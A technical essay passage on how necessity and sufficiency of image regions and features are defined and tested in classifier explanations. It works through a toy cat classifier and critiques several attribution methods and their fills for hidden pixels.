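Removal tests have the most difficulty when two cues are each enough for the classification. Suppose a simpler classifier outputs "cat" when it detects ears or a tail, and the photograph shows both. Hiding either one changes nothing because the other is still visible. Someone who tests the cues one at a time will find that neither matters, although together they account for the whole classification. Pearl's probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cue, is also zero for each.

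Comparing this rule with others shows how differently removal and membership in every sufficient set behave.

| Rule, with every cue visible | Minimal sets that pass removal | Cues in every sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A}, {B} | A, B |
| A or B | {A, B} | none |
| Any two of A, B, C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | none |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} | none |

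When both cues are indispensable, a minimal necessary explanation contains only one of them, because hiding either one loses the label. When neither is indispensable, it contains both, because the label is lost only when both are hidden. A large minimal set is therefore a sign of redundancy, not a list of features the classifier needs. The two-out-of-three rule comes from Huang and colleagues, who use it as an example of a prediction with no necessary features.

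Redundancy also explains why the regions optimised for removal in the brain scans touched every haemorrhage, since any haemorrhage left visible could keep the score high.

Testing features one at a time is still common. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) study explanations that language models give for their own decisions. In one of their tasks, a model rates the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and names the three kinds of risky content that most influenced the rating. Each prompt contains three or four risky passages. To measure how necessary a passage is, they delete only that passage and record how often the rating changes over three trials. If two passages would each justify the top rating, deleting either one might not change the rating, and both would then get a necessity score near zero. Their comparison of sets of features has the same problem, because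 they average the features' individual scores instead of deleting the features together.

Necessity and sufficiency scores can also rank the same features differently. Pawar and colleagues found that the two rankings of the cited features had correlations between 0.38 and 0.87 in this task, depending on the model, and only 0.18 to 0.35 in a second task, where the models matched clients with financial advisors. Redundancy between features would make the rankings differ, but so would other interactions between features, and the correlations alone can't distinguish these causes.

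### When the score falls part of the way, or too far

In the cat example the score is always 1 or 0, so removal, comprehensiveness and return to baseline agree. They can differ when the score can also take values between 0 and 1.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog". For a photograph of a cat with a dog behind it, the score for "cat" is 0.90. The average score for "cat" over the reference photographs is 0.30.

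| Region hidden | Score for "cat" | Label | Comprehensiveness | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 0.60 | cat | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Whole cat | 0.05 | dog | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Cat and dog | 0.30 | dog | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Hiding the face lowers the score by a third. The face gets some credit for this partial drop under comprehensiveness, but it fails the other two tests because the label does not change and the score stays far above the baseline.

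Hiding the whole cat produces the largest fall in the "cat" output because the dog is now the only animal in view. The cat region therefore scores highest on comprehensiveness, and it passes removal. But with ε = 0.1 it fails to return the output to its baseline. The output falls too far because the classifier is now nearly certain that the picture shows a dog, rather than uninformed about it. To pass this test, the region must also include the dog, even though the dog is evidence against "cat".

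Which result is right depends on what the explanation is meant to show, and someone has to state that before anyone can choose the test. If it is meant to show what supports the label, the dog doesn't belong in it, and comprehensiveness is the better measure. If it is meant to contain everything in the picture that the classifier used, leaving the dog out is an error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a selected set of features doesn't settle such questions, since people can read the same set as what the prediction depends on or as what is enough to support it.

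Hiding the marked pixels can also change the label when most of the relevant evidence remains. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "colobus", a kind of monkey. With the marked pixels hidden, the label changes to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The marked pixels pass the removal test because they determine which of two similar classes the network assigns, but the rest of the picture is still enough for it to assign a monkey class.

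The opposite can happen in a classifier with two classes. If the baseline is the average score for a class, 0.55, hiding a region can lower the score from 0.95 to exactly the baseline without changing the label. And if the original score is already within ε of the baseline, the empty region is ε-necessary. This is reasonable when the photograph has no effect on the output, but less so when strong evidence for the class and strong evidence against it cancel out.

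### One chosen change or any change

Removal and contrast give the same result for the cat because each cue has only one alternative value, whereas a pixel has millions. They can differ even with three values, as in an example from Darwiche and Ji where a grade average is low, medium or high. A classifier rejects a college applicant with a low test score, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. One of the contrastive explanations is the grade average together with the essay. Changing the essay to a pass reverses the rejection if the grade average also changes to high, but not if it changes to low.

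This set fails the removal test if the fill for grades is "low" and passes if it is "high". The contrastive definition avoids the choice of fill by requiring only that some change works, but the applicant doesn't learn from it which one.

Experiments by Pawar and colleagues show a similar effect. When they replaced a risky passage with another expression of the same kind of risk, the most prominently cited feature had an average necessity score of 0.311. When they used a replacement designed to contrast with the original, the average rose to 0.706. Both figures accurately measure what the models did, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of how much the feature mattered.

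The contrastive test also covers cases in which there is nothing to remove. E is the version of the cat classifier that rejects any picture with a dog's muzzle. The photograph has no muzzle, and hiding the place where one might be still leaves it without one, so E fails the removal test. It passes only the contrastive test, because adding a muzzle is enough to lose the label "cat".

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, with brain scans that a classifier labels tumour-free. Masking can help locate a tumour that the classifier has detected, but it is much less useful for explaining why the classifier detected none. They instead look for a small change to the scan that changes the label to "tumour". Their program finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour", takes the pixel values from the region that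 explains that label, and gradually moves the pixels in a small rectangle of the original scan towards those values. If the label doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle.

One success proves that the altered region passes the contrastive test, because the test requires only one suitable change. A failed search proves little, since the program tries a tiny fraction of the possible changes. A success also does not show that the change is medically meaningful. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and a small alteration that triggers the diagnosis without looking like disease is a fault worth finding. A contrastive region may therefore contain no evidence for the original label. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, earlier work in logic had already connected such regions with adversarial examples,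 which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

Kelly and Chockler extend sufficiency from one fill to many by requiring the label to survive all of them, and remark that necessary explanations have no natural extension of this kind. The remark is correct if the extension must require every possible fill to remove the label. No region could pass that test, because its original pixels are one of the possible fills and would leave the label unchanged. The possible fills for a cat's face also include another cat's face, which wouldn't remove the label either.

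If "some" replaces "all", however, the extension becomes the contrastive explanation, which Kelly and Chockler define in the same paper and which does not seem unnatural. Hiding S and keeping R are the same operation, so S passes the removal test exactly when R fails the retention test with the same fill, which is the simplest test of sufficiency. Likewise, S passes the contrastive test exactly when R fails the strictest test of sufficiency, which requires R to be sufficient for every value.

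A second extension varies how much of R is visible instead of what replaces S. The classifier must lose the label whenever S is hidden, whether or not the rest of the photograph is visible. Unless this condition holds, a reader cannot say without qualification that the classifier requires at least one of the selected pixels. {A, C} meets the condition in the cat example, but the large area of the ladybug photograph does not.

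The cat example also tests one of Kelly and Chockler's lemmas, in which contrastive explanations are equivalent to single-context sufficient explanations, and both are equivalent to what Halpern calls actual causes. The equivalence is false for the photograph being explained, because the sufficient sets {A, B} and {C, D} have no counterpart among the four contrastive sets. It can be restored by starting from the fully hidden image. Revealing {A, B} there changes "not cat" to "cat", so {A, B} is a contrastive explanation of why the blank picture is not a cat, which is a different question from why the photograph is a cat.

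### Belonging to every sufficient set

Huang and colleagues prove that a single check can determine whether a feature t belongs to every sufficient set, without finding all the sets, of which there may be an enormous number. The check is to fix every other feature at its original value and see whether changing t can change the label. If it can't, the other features are sufficient without t, so some minimal sufficient set doesn't contain t. If it can, every sufficient set contains t, because a sufficient set without t would still preserve the label after all the other features except t were added to it.

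A feature is in every sufficient set exactly when it is a contrastive explanation by itself. This makes necessity fast to check for decision trees and monotonic classifiers, but even one check can be hard for a neural network. It also suggests that few photographs have many necessary pixels, since changing one pixel rarely changes the label.

The result depends on the strict definition of sufficiency. With the muzzle rule, the minimal sets that keep "cat" for every value of the other features are {A, B, E} and {C, D, E}, so the absence of a muzzle is the only necessary feature of the photograph. With a single harmless fill, the minimal sets are again {A, B} and {C, D}, and no feature is necessary. The proof also fails with a single fill, because it requires a sufficient set to stay sufficient as more features are fixed. The ladybug's small region stops being sufficient when a few more pixels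 are fixed.

Even this definition differs from the ordinary one in what it guarantees. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, who define a necessary characteristic in the same way, consider the rule

(X and Y and Z) or (not X and not Y and Z)

applied to a case where all three are true. The only sufficient set is {X, Y, Z}, so all three are necessary, and changing any one of them reverses the decision. Changing X and Y together does not. A program that checks whether two lamps match would behave like this: switching off either lamp breaks the match, and switching off both restores it. {X, Y} is therefore a set of necessary characteristics that fails the removal test. Darwiche and Hirth prove that when a decision survives such a change, it does so for entirely different reasons, in that the old and new cases have no sufficient set of characteristics in common. What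 the definition captures is necessity for the present reasons, and the same label may still be available for others.

The definition remains in use. *ExplAIner* (2026), which describes a language for asking questions about classifiers, calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set, minimal or not. The two definitions are equivalent because every sufficient set contains a minimal one.

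The meaning of the related term "necessary reason" has varied more. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) use it for the set of all necessary characteristics, but only when that set is the decision's single sufficient reason. Darwiche and Ji (2022) use it for contrastive explanations, and *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) treats "necessary reason" and "contrastive explanation" as interchangeable. The cat has no necessary reason under the 2020 definition but four under the 2022 one. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* attributes the 2022 definition to the 2020 paper.

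## Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

No pair of cues in the cat example passes both tests. The ears and nose, {A, B}, keep the label "cat" on their own, but hiding them does not remove it. Hiding the ears and tail, {A, C}, removes the label, but those two cues are not enough to keep it. People who read that a region is the reason for a label probably expect it to pass both tests. Several methods now search for regions that pass both, or combine the results of the two tests in one score.

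### How the two kinds of set determine each other

In the cat example, every minimal set that passes the removal test breaks both routes, so it contains one cue from each sufficient pair, {A, B} and {C, D}. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. A hitting set is minimal if, after dropping any one of its members, it no longer shares a member with at least one set in the collection.

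*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives the general rule for definitions that consider every possible value of the features. The minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and the reverse is also true. For the cat, this table gives the cue that each sufficient set shares with each contrastive set:

| | {A, C} | {A, D} | {B, C} | {B, D} |
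|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | A | B | B |
| {C, D} | C | D | C | D |

No cell is empty. {A, C} is not sufficient, and it duly misses one of the contrastive sets, {B, D}.

The rule comes from work on diagnosing faulty devices, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) credits to Reiter. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes it as instrumental in listing all the explanations of a decision. Suppose we know only that {A, B} is sufficient. Its minimal hitting sets are {A} and {B}, so we try hiding the ears. The label stays, so the rest of the picture must contain another sufficient set, and searching there gives {C, D}. The procedure can also find overlapping sets, such as {A, B} and {B, C}, which the method of Carter and colleagues cannot.

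It also follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. Complete lists of the two kinds of set therefore contain the same features, grouped differently. Most tools return only one set, which may not include all of these features.

With a single fill for hidden pixels, hiding a region that overlaps every sufficient set always loses the label, because the rest of the picture contains no sufficient set. The converse, that any region whose removal loses the label overlaps every sufficient set, requires a monotonic classifier. It fails in the ladybug photograph, where the large area that passes the removal test does not touch the small sufficient region. Kelly and Chockler prove that every sufficient explanation overlaps every necessary one for monotonic classifiers. For other classifiers, they prove it only when the sufficient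 region keeps the label in many contexts, including the photograph with the necessary region covered.

### The smallest regions that pass both tests

To pass both tests, a region of the cat picture must contain one whole route and break the other. Any three cues will do, and no two will. Other rules give different results:

| Rule, with every cue visible | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removal sets | Minimal sets that pass both |
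|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A or B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Any two of A, B, C | any pair | any pair | any pair |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | {A, B}, {C, D} | one cue from each pair | any three cues |

The cues in such a set can have different roles. In {A, B, C}, the ears and nose produce the label, and the tail is included only because removing it blocks the other route. Removing the paws would block that route just as well, but the set omits them. A region that passes both tests can therefore omit evidence that the classifier would use, and a heatmap of the region would not show each cue's role.

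Kelly and Chockler call a minimal region that passes both tests a complete explanation. (Srinivas and Fleuret had earlier used "completeness" to mean that the model's output could be recovered from the saliency map and the image.) Kelly and Chockler argue that a complete explanation always exists because the whole image passes both tests if no smaller region does. This assumes that a blank image gets a different label from the original. If a monotonic classifier outputs "cat" for a black square, it will output "cat" whatever we hide, and no region can pass the removal test.

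One program builds two images from a ranking of the pixels. The first starts blank and gains pixels in ranked order, while the second starts as the full photograph and loses the same pixels. The program stops when the classifier gives the first image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives the second that label. The selected pixels form a region that passes both tests, though it may not be minimal. Without this region, a photograph of a ladybug is labelled "leaf beetle" and one of a washbasin is labelled "toilet seat".

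The definition of a δ-complete explanation requires at least δ times the original confidence in both tests, including for the new label after removal, but the program applies this threshold only to the retention test. For example, the network wrongly labels one photograph "ox" with confidence 0.29. The selected region scores 0.298, and the rest of the image is labeled "moped" with confidence 0.133. With δ = 1, this region satisfies the program but not the definition, because 0.133 is below 0.29.

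### Matching the original confidence

Kelly and Chockler also define a 1-complete explanation, which must give the classifier the same confidence as the full photograph. In practice they require a match to four decimal places. Averaged over their classifiers and collections of photographs, these explanations covered about 53% of the image with the ranking from ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. With ReX, about 4% of the image was enough to recover the label.

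The classifiers do not necessarily need half the image to recognise an object, because some pixels may be included only to adjust the confidence score. The washbasin's complete explanation scores 0.757, above the original 0.6, so the program keeps adding low-ranked pixels to lower the score, and the resulting region covers 82% of the photograph. Kelly and Chockler call the added pixels adjustment pixels. The classifier also labels these pixels "washbasin" on their own, but adding them to the explanation makes it less confident.

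The three tools differ much less here than on sufficiency, which Kelly and Chockler take as a sign that all the rankings perform well. The measure may instead be poor at distinguishing between rankings. Most of the pixels it counts come after the label is already secure, and the stopping point depends on when the score happens to reach an exact value. The standard deviations are large, between 28% and 31% of the image.

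### Trading one property against the other

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, replaces the two pass-or-fail tests with a weighted sum of two distances. With R as the rest of the image and Z as a random fill, the method looks for a region S of limited size that minimises

α·|s(x) − E[s(x(S, Z))]| + (1 − α)·|E[s(x(R, Z))] − E[s(Z)]|

The first distance is the one that defines ε-sufficiency, and the second is the one that defines ε-necessity. The weight α runs from 0, which considers only necessity, to 1, which considers only sufficiency. In the cat example the distances are all 0 or 1:

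| Region | Distance from original | Distance from baseline | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 − α |
| {A, C} | 1 | 0 | α |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the region is allowed three cues, any α strictly between 0 and 1 leads to a set that passes both tests. If it is allowed only two, the method returns a sufficient pair when α is above one half and a pair that passes the removal test when α is below one half. All six pairs tie when α is exactly one half.

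A low weighted sum limits both distances. If the sum is ε, the region is (ε/α)-sufficient and (ε/(1 − α))-necessary. With α = 0.5 and a sum of 0.1, each distance is at most 0.2. With α = 0.9 and the same sum, the limit on the distance from baseline is 1, which any region meets. Bharti and colleagues varied α for a model that predicts from ten features whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. When they allowed three features per explanation, the selected features changed steadily as α rose.

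They also prove that the sufficient and necessary regions overlap under two conditions. The tolerance ε must be less than half the difference between the original score and the baseline, and one of the regions must keep its property however much we add to it. Suppose a super-sufficient region, which stays sufficient whatever we add, did not overlap a necessary region. Hiding the necessary region would leave the whole sufficient region visible, so the score would be within ε of the original. The score would also be within ε of the baseline, because the hidden region is necessary. It can't be within ε of both, because they are more than 2ε apart.

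If both regions have the stronger property, their union does too. It follows that some region with a weighted sum of at most ε is at least as large as the larger of the two and smaller than their sizes added together. For the cat, both sizes are 2, so this bound allows two or three cues. The union of {A, B} and {A, C} has three. Under the rule "any two of A, B, C", the same pair can serve as both regions, so their union has only two cues, the lower limit. The bound is harder to use for photographs because confirming the stronger properties means testing every larger region.

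Another theorem connects the weighted sum to Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result among the players in a game, here S and the rest of the image. According to the theorem, the Shapley value of S is at least the original score minus the baseline, minus the weighted sum. As printed, the theorem covers any α, but {A, B} is a counterexample when α is above 1/2. The ears and nose contribute 1 if they are revealed first and 0 if the tail and paws are already visible, so their Shapley value is 1/2, while the claimed lower bound is α. The theorem does hold for α = 1/2, the value used in the paper's discussion of it.

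### Brain scans, smiles and strawberries

The brain scans mentioned earlier came from an experiment with this objective. Bharti and colleagues took 20 scans that a ResNet18 network classified as showing a haemorrhage and optimised a separate mask for each scan with α at 0, 0.5 and 1. One patient had bleeding in both frontal lobes. The sufficient region contained only the bleeding on the left, while the necessary region contained both.

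The regions for α = 0.5 were nearly identical to the necessary ones in some of these scans. The theory predicts this when the sufficient region lies inside the necessary one, because the necessary region already passes both tests.

When Bharti and colleagues hid all the bleeding in both lobes, the model's output fell to about 0.64, the same as for an average scan. The region is necessary in the sense that hiding it returns the output to its baseline. But if the classifier reports a haemorrhage whenever the output is above 0.5, it would still report one here, so the region would fail a removal test based on the label. A doctor told that the region was necessary for the diagnosis would probably assume that hiding it changes the label.

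The standard tools in the comparison, such as Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, found no necessary regions, although many of them found sufficient ones at low cut-offs. This is partly because the new masks were judged on the quantity they had been optimised for. A more basic reason is that a tool can find a sufficient region by locating any one bleed, whereas a necessary region has to include part of every bleed.

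The other image experiment used celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ and a classifier that detects smiles with about 94% accuracy. This time Bharti and colleagues trained one network to produce sufficient masks and another to produce necessary ones, and compared them on 100 smiling faces. The sufficient masks covered just the smile. To test the masks, the researchers kept part of each face and had a generative model fill in the rest. When they kept the mouth, the classifier still detected a smile. When they hid the mouth and kept everything else, the generated faces also consistently smiled, so the mouth region was not necessary. The necessary masks added mainly the dimples and eyes. When those were hidden too, half of the generated faces had no smile.

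Bharti and colleagues conclude that the sufficient masks miss important features. Those features may be evidence of a smile in the photographs that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the classifier uses only the mouth. When the mouth is hidden, the generative model can still infer from the eyes and cheeks that the person is smiling and draw a smiling mouth, which the classifier then detects. Covering the mouth with a grey rectangle instead might have been enough to lose the label.

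One of their own results helps to explain this. Suppose the fill follows the true distribution of images that match the visible part, and the classifier outputs the true probability of the label. Then a region is sufficient if the rest of the image adds almost no information about the label to what the region provides, and necessary if the rest alone provides almost none. By this standard the mouth is not necessary, because dimples are good evidence of a smile, but this does not show whether the classifier uses them.

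The masks for necessity also did better on sufficiency than the sufficient masks did. They were slightly larger, and the extra area brought the score closer to the original. A better sufficiency score therefore doesn't show that a method was designed to find sufficient regions, unless the regions being compared are the same size.

Redundancy is easiest to see when a photograph contains several objects of one class. Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen such scenes, including a basket of strawberries and a row of monitors. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small region that preserves the output when the rest is replaced with distorted and blurred copies of the same photograph. The resulting masks keep only one or a few of the objects, while methods that measure sensitivity tend to highlight all of them.

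Trędowicz and colleagues defend this behaviour by saying that "only a fraction of the visible evidence is necessary". They seem to mean that a fraction is enough. Probably no single strawberry is necessary in the removal sense, not even the one the mask selects, since the classifier could use any of the others. "Necessary" can easily come to mean "included in a minimal sufficient set", as it seems to here.

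### Pearl's probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the definitions for a possible cause X and an outcome Y, each either true or false. For the cat, X can be "the ears are visible" and Y can be "the label is cat".

- The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that Y would have been false without X, among cases where both are true.
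- The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that Y would become true if we made X true, among cases where both are false.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, is the chance that Y would be true with X and false without it, among all cases.

Suppose each of the four cues is visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The nose, tail and paws then have eight equally likely combinations. The ears determine the label in the three combinations where the nose is visible and the tail and paws are not both visible, so PNS is 3/8.

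For PN, we consider only pictures that show the ears and get the label "cat". This happens in five of the eight combinations, and hiding the ears would lose the label in three of them, so PN is 3/5. For PS, we consider pictures with hidden ears and no "cat" label. There are six such combinations, and revealing the ears would produce the label in three, so PS is 1/2. The three numbers satisfy the identity

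PNS = Pr(X and Y)·PN + Pr(not X and not Y)·PS

which here is (5/16)(3/5) + (6/16)(1/2) = 3/8.

Hiding the ears in the actual photograph, where all four cues are visible, does not change the label. This is consistent with the PN of 3/5, which describes a population of pictures in which the other cues are often missing. If the population contains only this photograph, PN is 0. Watson and colleagues measure how often the ears are visible when the label is "cat", which gives 5/7. A paper could report any of these three numbers as the necessity of the ears.

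### Three adaptations

Methods that adapt these ideas differ in which cases they count. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues) uses one image and no probabilities. It defines sufficiency as the score with only the selected features visible, and necessity as the drop in the score when those features are hidden, both divided by the original score. FANS, introduced in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024), uses a sample of other inputs that resemble the original in the selected features. TimePNS, introduced in *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), explains classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings, and uses one input with many random fills.

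| Method | What varies | Quantity named sufficiency | Quantity named necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY | nothing | share of the score kept in the retention test | share of the score lost in the removal test |
| FANS | similar inputs, and which selected features are changed | how often removal changes the output, where retention preserves it | how often retention preserves the output, where removal changes it |
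| TimePNS | the fill | how often retention keeps the label, where removal loses it | how often removal loses the label, where retention keeps it |

FANS and TimePNS use "sufficiency" and "necessity" in opposite ways. FANS treats changing the features as the cause and a change in the output as the effect, while TimePNS treats the presence of the features as the cause and keeping the label as the effect. If visible ears are necessary for the label "cat", then hiding them is sufficient to lose it, so this counts as necessity in TimePNS and sufficiency in FANS. Each choice makes sense in its own paper, but the two methods' PS values come from different tests.

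Chen and colleagues use an example to show why they want to count other inputs. A model outputs 1 if the first feature exceeds the second by more than 1, and ignores the third. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 0, and it remains 0 whichever features we set to zero. A standard test therefore gives both the first and third features no importance. FANS gives the first feature some importance because changing it can change the output for other inputs where it has the same value. This is useful for learning the model's rule, but less so for explaining the one output, for the same reason that the ears' PN of 3/5 is misleading about the cat photograph.

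FANS also changes each selected feature with probability 1/2 rather than hiding the whole region. For the ears and tail, it hides both cues only a quarter of the time, so a set that always passes the ordinary removal test would pass this one in a quarter of the trials.

TimePNS has a different difficulty, because each of its probabilities is conditional on success in the other test. With a harmless fill that never varies, the cat example gives these values:

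| Region | SUNY sufficiency | SUNY necessity | TimePNS PS | TimePNS PN | TimePNS PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the ears and nose visible always preserves the label "cat", but their probability of sufficiency is undefined because it is conditioned on cases where hiding them changes the label, and no fill does this. Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) is conditioned only on the region being visible and the label being "cat", which we already know is true of the original picture.

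Ma and colleagues motivate their method with a heart recording that shows signs of a heart attack. One segment has a raised signal and another has a lowered signal that often accompanies it. Either segment alone is supposed to preserve the model's prediction, but hiding the raised segment changes the prediction and hiding the lowered one does not. This is impossible for a monotonic model, because if the lowered segment is sufficient, hiding the raised one cannot change the prediction. The example works only if the fill or something else in the recording counteracts the lowered segment.

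Computing PNS directly takes too much computation for training, so Ma and colleagues instead change one hidden factor in a learned model of the time series and measure how far the original class's score falls, provided that the initial mask preserves the label. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would count in favour of a factor even if the label stayed the same. Their final masks did well on ordinary retention and removal tests. In one recording from an epilepsy dataset, masks from three methods all preserved the prediction. Hiding the mask from one earlier method lowered the confidence by only 0.001, so that mask was sufficient but almost entirely redundant. The drop was 0.514 for another earlier method and 0.740 for TimePNS.

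SUNY produces separate heatmaps for its sufficiency and necessity scores. For photographs of two species of kingfisher, the sufficiency maps mark the head and neck, which the species share, and the necessity maps mark the belly, where the species differ. Xuan and colleagues use this difference, which an average of the two maps would have hidden, to explain why the classifier identified the right family but the wrong species: the bird's red belly was visible and looked like that of the other species.

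### What an average conceals

Some papers nevertheless combine the two results into one number. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which concerns classifiers of graphs such as molecules, defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of a sufficiency score and a necessity score:

2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

Unlike the ordinary average, the harmonic mean is close to zero whenever either score is, so a region that fails one test gets a low combined score even if it does well on the other.

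| Sufficiency | Necessity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Neither mean shows which test a region failed. The ordinary mean gives the same 0.5 to the ears and nose, to the ears and tail, and to a region with middling scores on both tests. The harmonic mean gives the ears and nose 0, as if they were irrelevant to the label, even though they are enough to produce it.

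*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that, for some tasks, an explanation consisting of the smallest part of a graph that is enough to identify the class has a faithfulness of zero. The paper concludes that such explanations are fundamentally misaligned with faithful ones, which highlight every possible cause of the prediction. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the explanation is meant to show. A score of zero is a fair warning if the explanation is meant to show everything that supports the class. If it is meant to show only a part that is enough, it is correct, and the zero comes entirely from testing for something it was not meant to show.

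A score that subtracts one test result from another can hide how a method did on each test. Xuan and colleagues compute an overall score by taking the average class score while important pixels are being restored and subtracting the average while they are being removed. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, SUNY has the best overall score, 0.5665, ahead of an older method called RISE with 0.5629. But RISE does slightly better on removal, where lower is better, with 0.1303 against 0.1323. SUNY is ahead overall only because it does better on restoration, with 0.6988 against 0.6932.

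## What replaces the hidden pixels and how it changes the result

In the cat example so far, hiding a cue has removed it and changed nothing else. Real fills can leave traces of the cue or add new features. A black rectangle over a cat's ears adds four sharp edges, a blurred patch still shows roughly where the ears are, and a program that paints over the gap may paint new ears. The choice of fill can therefore decide whether a region passes, even with the same classifier and photograph.

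Three simplified fills show this. A black fill removes every cue it covers. Blur removes the nose and paws, which are small, but leaves the ears and tail recognisable. Random content restores each covered cue with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The table gives the probability that the classifier outputs "cat".

| Picture given to the classifier | Black | Blur | Random content |
|---|---|---|---|
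| Keep {A, B}, hide the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep {B}, hide the rest | 0 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Hide {A, C}, keep the rest | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Hide everything | 0 | 0 | 7/16 |

When black covers the ears and tail, {A, C}, neither route is complete and the classifier no longer outputs "cat". If random content covers them instead, the nose and paws are still visible, so "cat" returns whenever the ears or the tail reappear, which happens with probability 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. When random content covers all four cues, each route is complete with probability 1/4, and at least one is complete with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16.

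The ears and tail therefore pass the return-to-baseline test when the hidden pixels are black, because the score and the baseline are both 0. With random content, the score stays 5/16 above the baseline, so they fail, and only the full set of cues passes at a tolerance of 0.1.

When the hidden pixels are blurred, the nose passes the retention test because the blurred ears supply the rest of the evidence the classifier needs. The test therefore shows that the nose is sufficient when a blurred copy of the cat surrounds it, which is a weaker claim than "the nose is sufficient."

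### The question behind each fill

| Fill | Question | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Does the label survive if this area is black? | The edges and colour of the area can count as evidence |
| Mean colour | Does it survive if this area is a flat, average colour? | Large flat patches are rare in photographs too |
| Blur | Does the fine detail matter, given the coarse layout? | Large shapes and colours stay visible |
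| Noise | Does the label survive next to meaningless texture? | The texture may resemble some class |
| Another image | Does the visible evidence outweigh evidence for something else? | The result depends on the image chosen |
| Generated content | Does the label survive if the area holds something plausible? | The generator may redraw the hidden cue |

Researchers often say they replace hidden pixels with "zero", which can mean two different colours. Many programs subtract the average colour from an image before passing it to the network. Setting pixels to zero before that step makes them black, while setting them to zero afterwards makes them the average colour.

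No fill in the table is neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trace the popularity of black fill to the idea that inputs near zero have little effect on a simple model. They find no clear justification for black or any of the usual alternatives. Generated content looks the most natural but changes the question the most, as when the generative model redrew the hidden smiles in the celebrity portraits.

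Some methods mix fills. SEAMS, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues use to find small sufficient regions, builds each test picture from three sources:

M·x + M″·d + N·b, where M″ = min(1 − M, α) and N = 1 − M − M″

Here x is the photograph, b is a heavily blurred copy, and d is a distorted copy that the program has rotated, flipped, swirled, recoloured and partly cut out. M is the mask, which can take values from 0 to 1. Where M is 0, the fill is αd + (1 − α)b. The distorted copy is there to stop the search from relying on textures and colours that survive blurring. The blurred copy keeps the general layout, which reduces the artefacts that large blank areas cause.

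The program starts α at 0.25 and adjusts it during the search. A penalty pushes α down because it also controls how much of the image the mask may select. When the goal was to preserve a class probability, the average final value was 0.017 on the vision transformer ViT-S/16 and 0.012 on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. The final fill is therefore, on average, more than 98% blur and less than 2% distorted copy.

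Trędowicz and colleagues also scored the same masks with a plain grey fill:

| Photograph | Class probability, grey fill | Class probability, blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

They call the grey figures conservative lower bounds and describe the gap as a measure of how much a mask relies on the blurred context. The second description is better. The carousel's pixels are enough to identify it with either fill. The coucal's pixels are enough when the rest of the photograph is blurred, but not when it is grey. To judge the blur results, you would also want the score of the fully blurred photograph, since a mask adds little if that score is already high.

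### Insertion and deletion curves

The tests so far need a definite region, and therefore a cut-off. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) avoided the cut-off by testing a whole ranking of pixels. Their method for making saliency maps, RISE, runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel was visible. They defined two curves to compare RISE with other methods.

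The deletion curve takes four steps:

1. Record the class score for the original photograph.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value and record the score again.
3. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until the whole picture has that value.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

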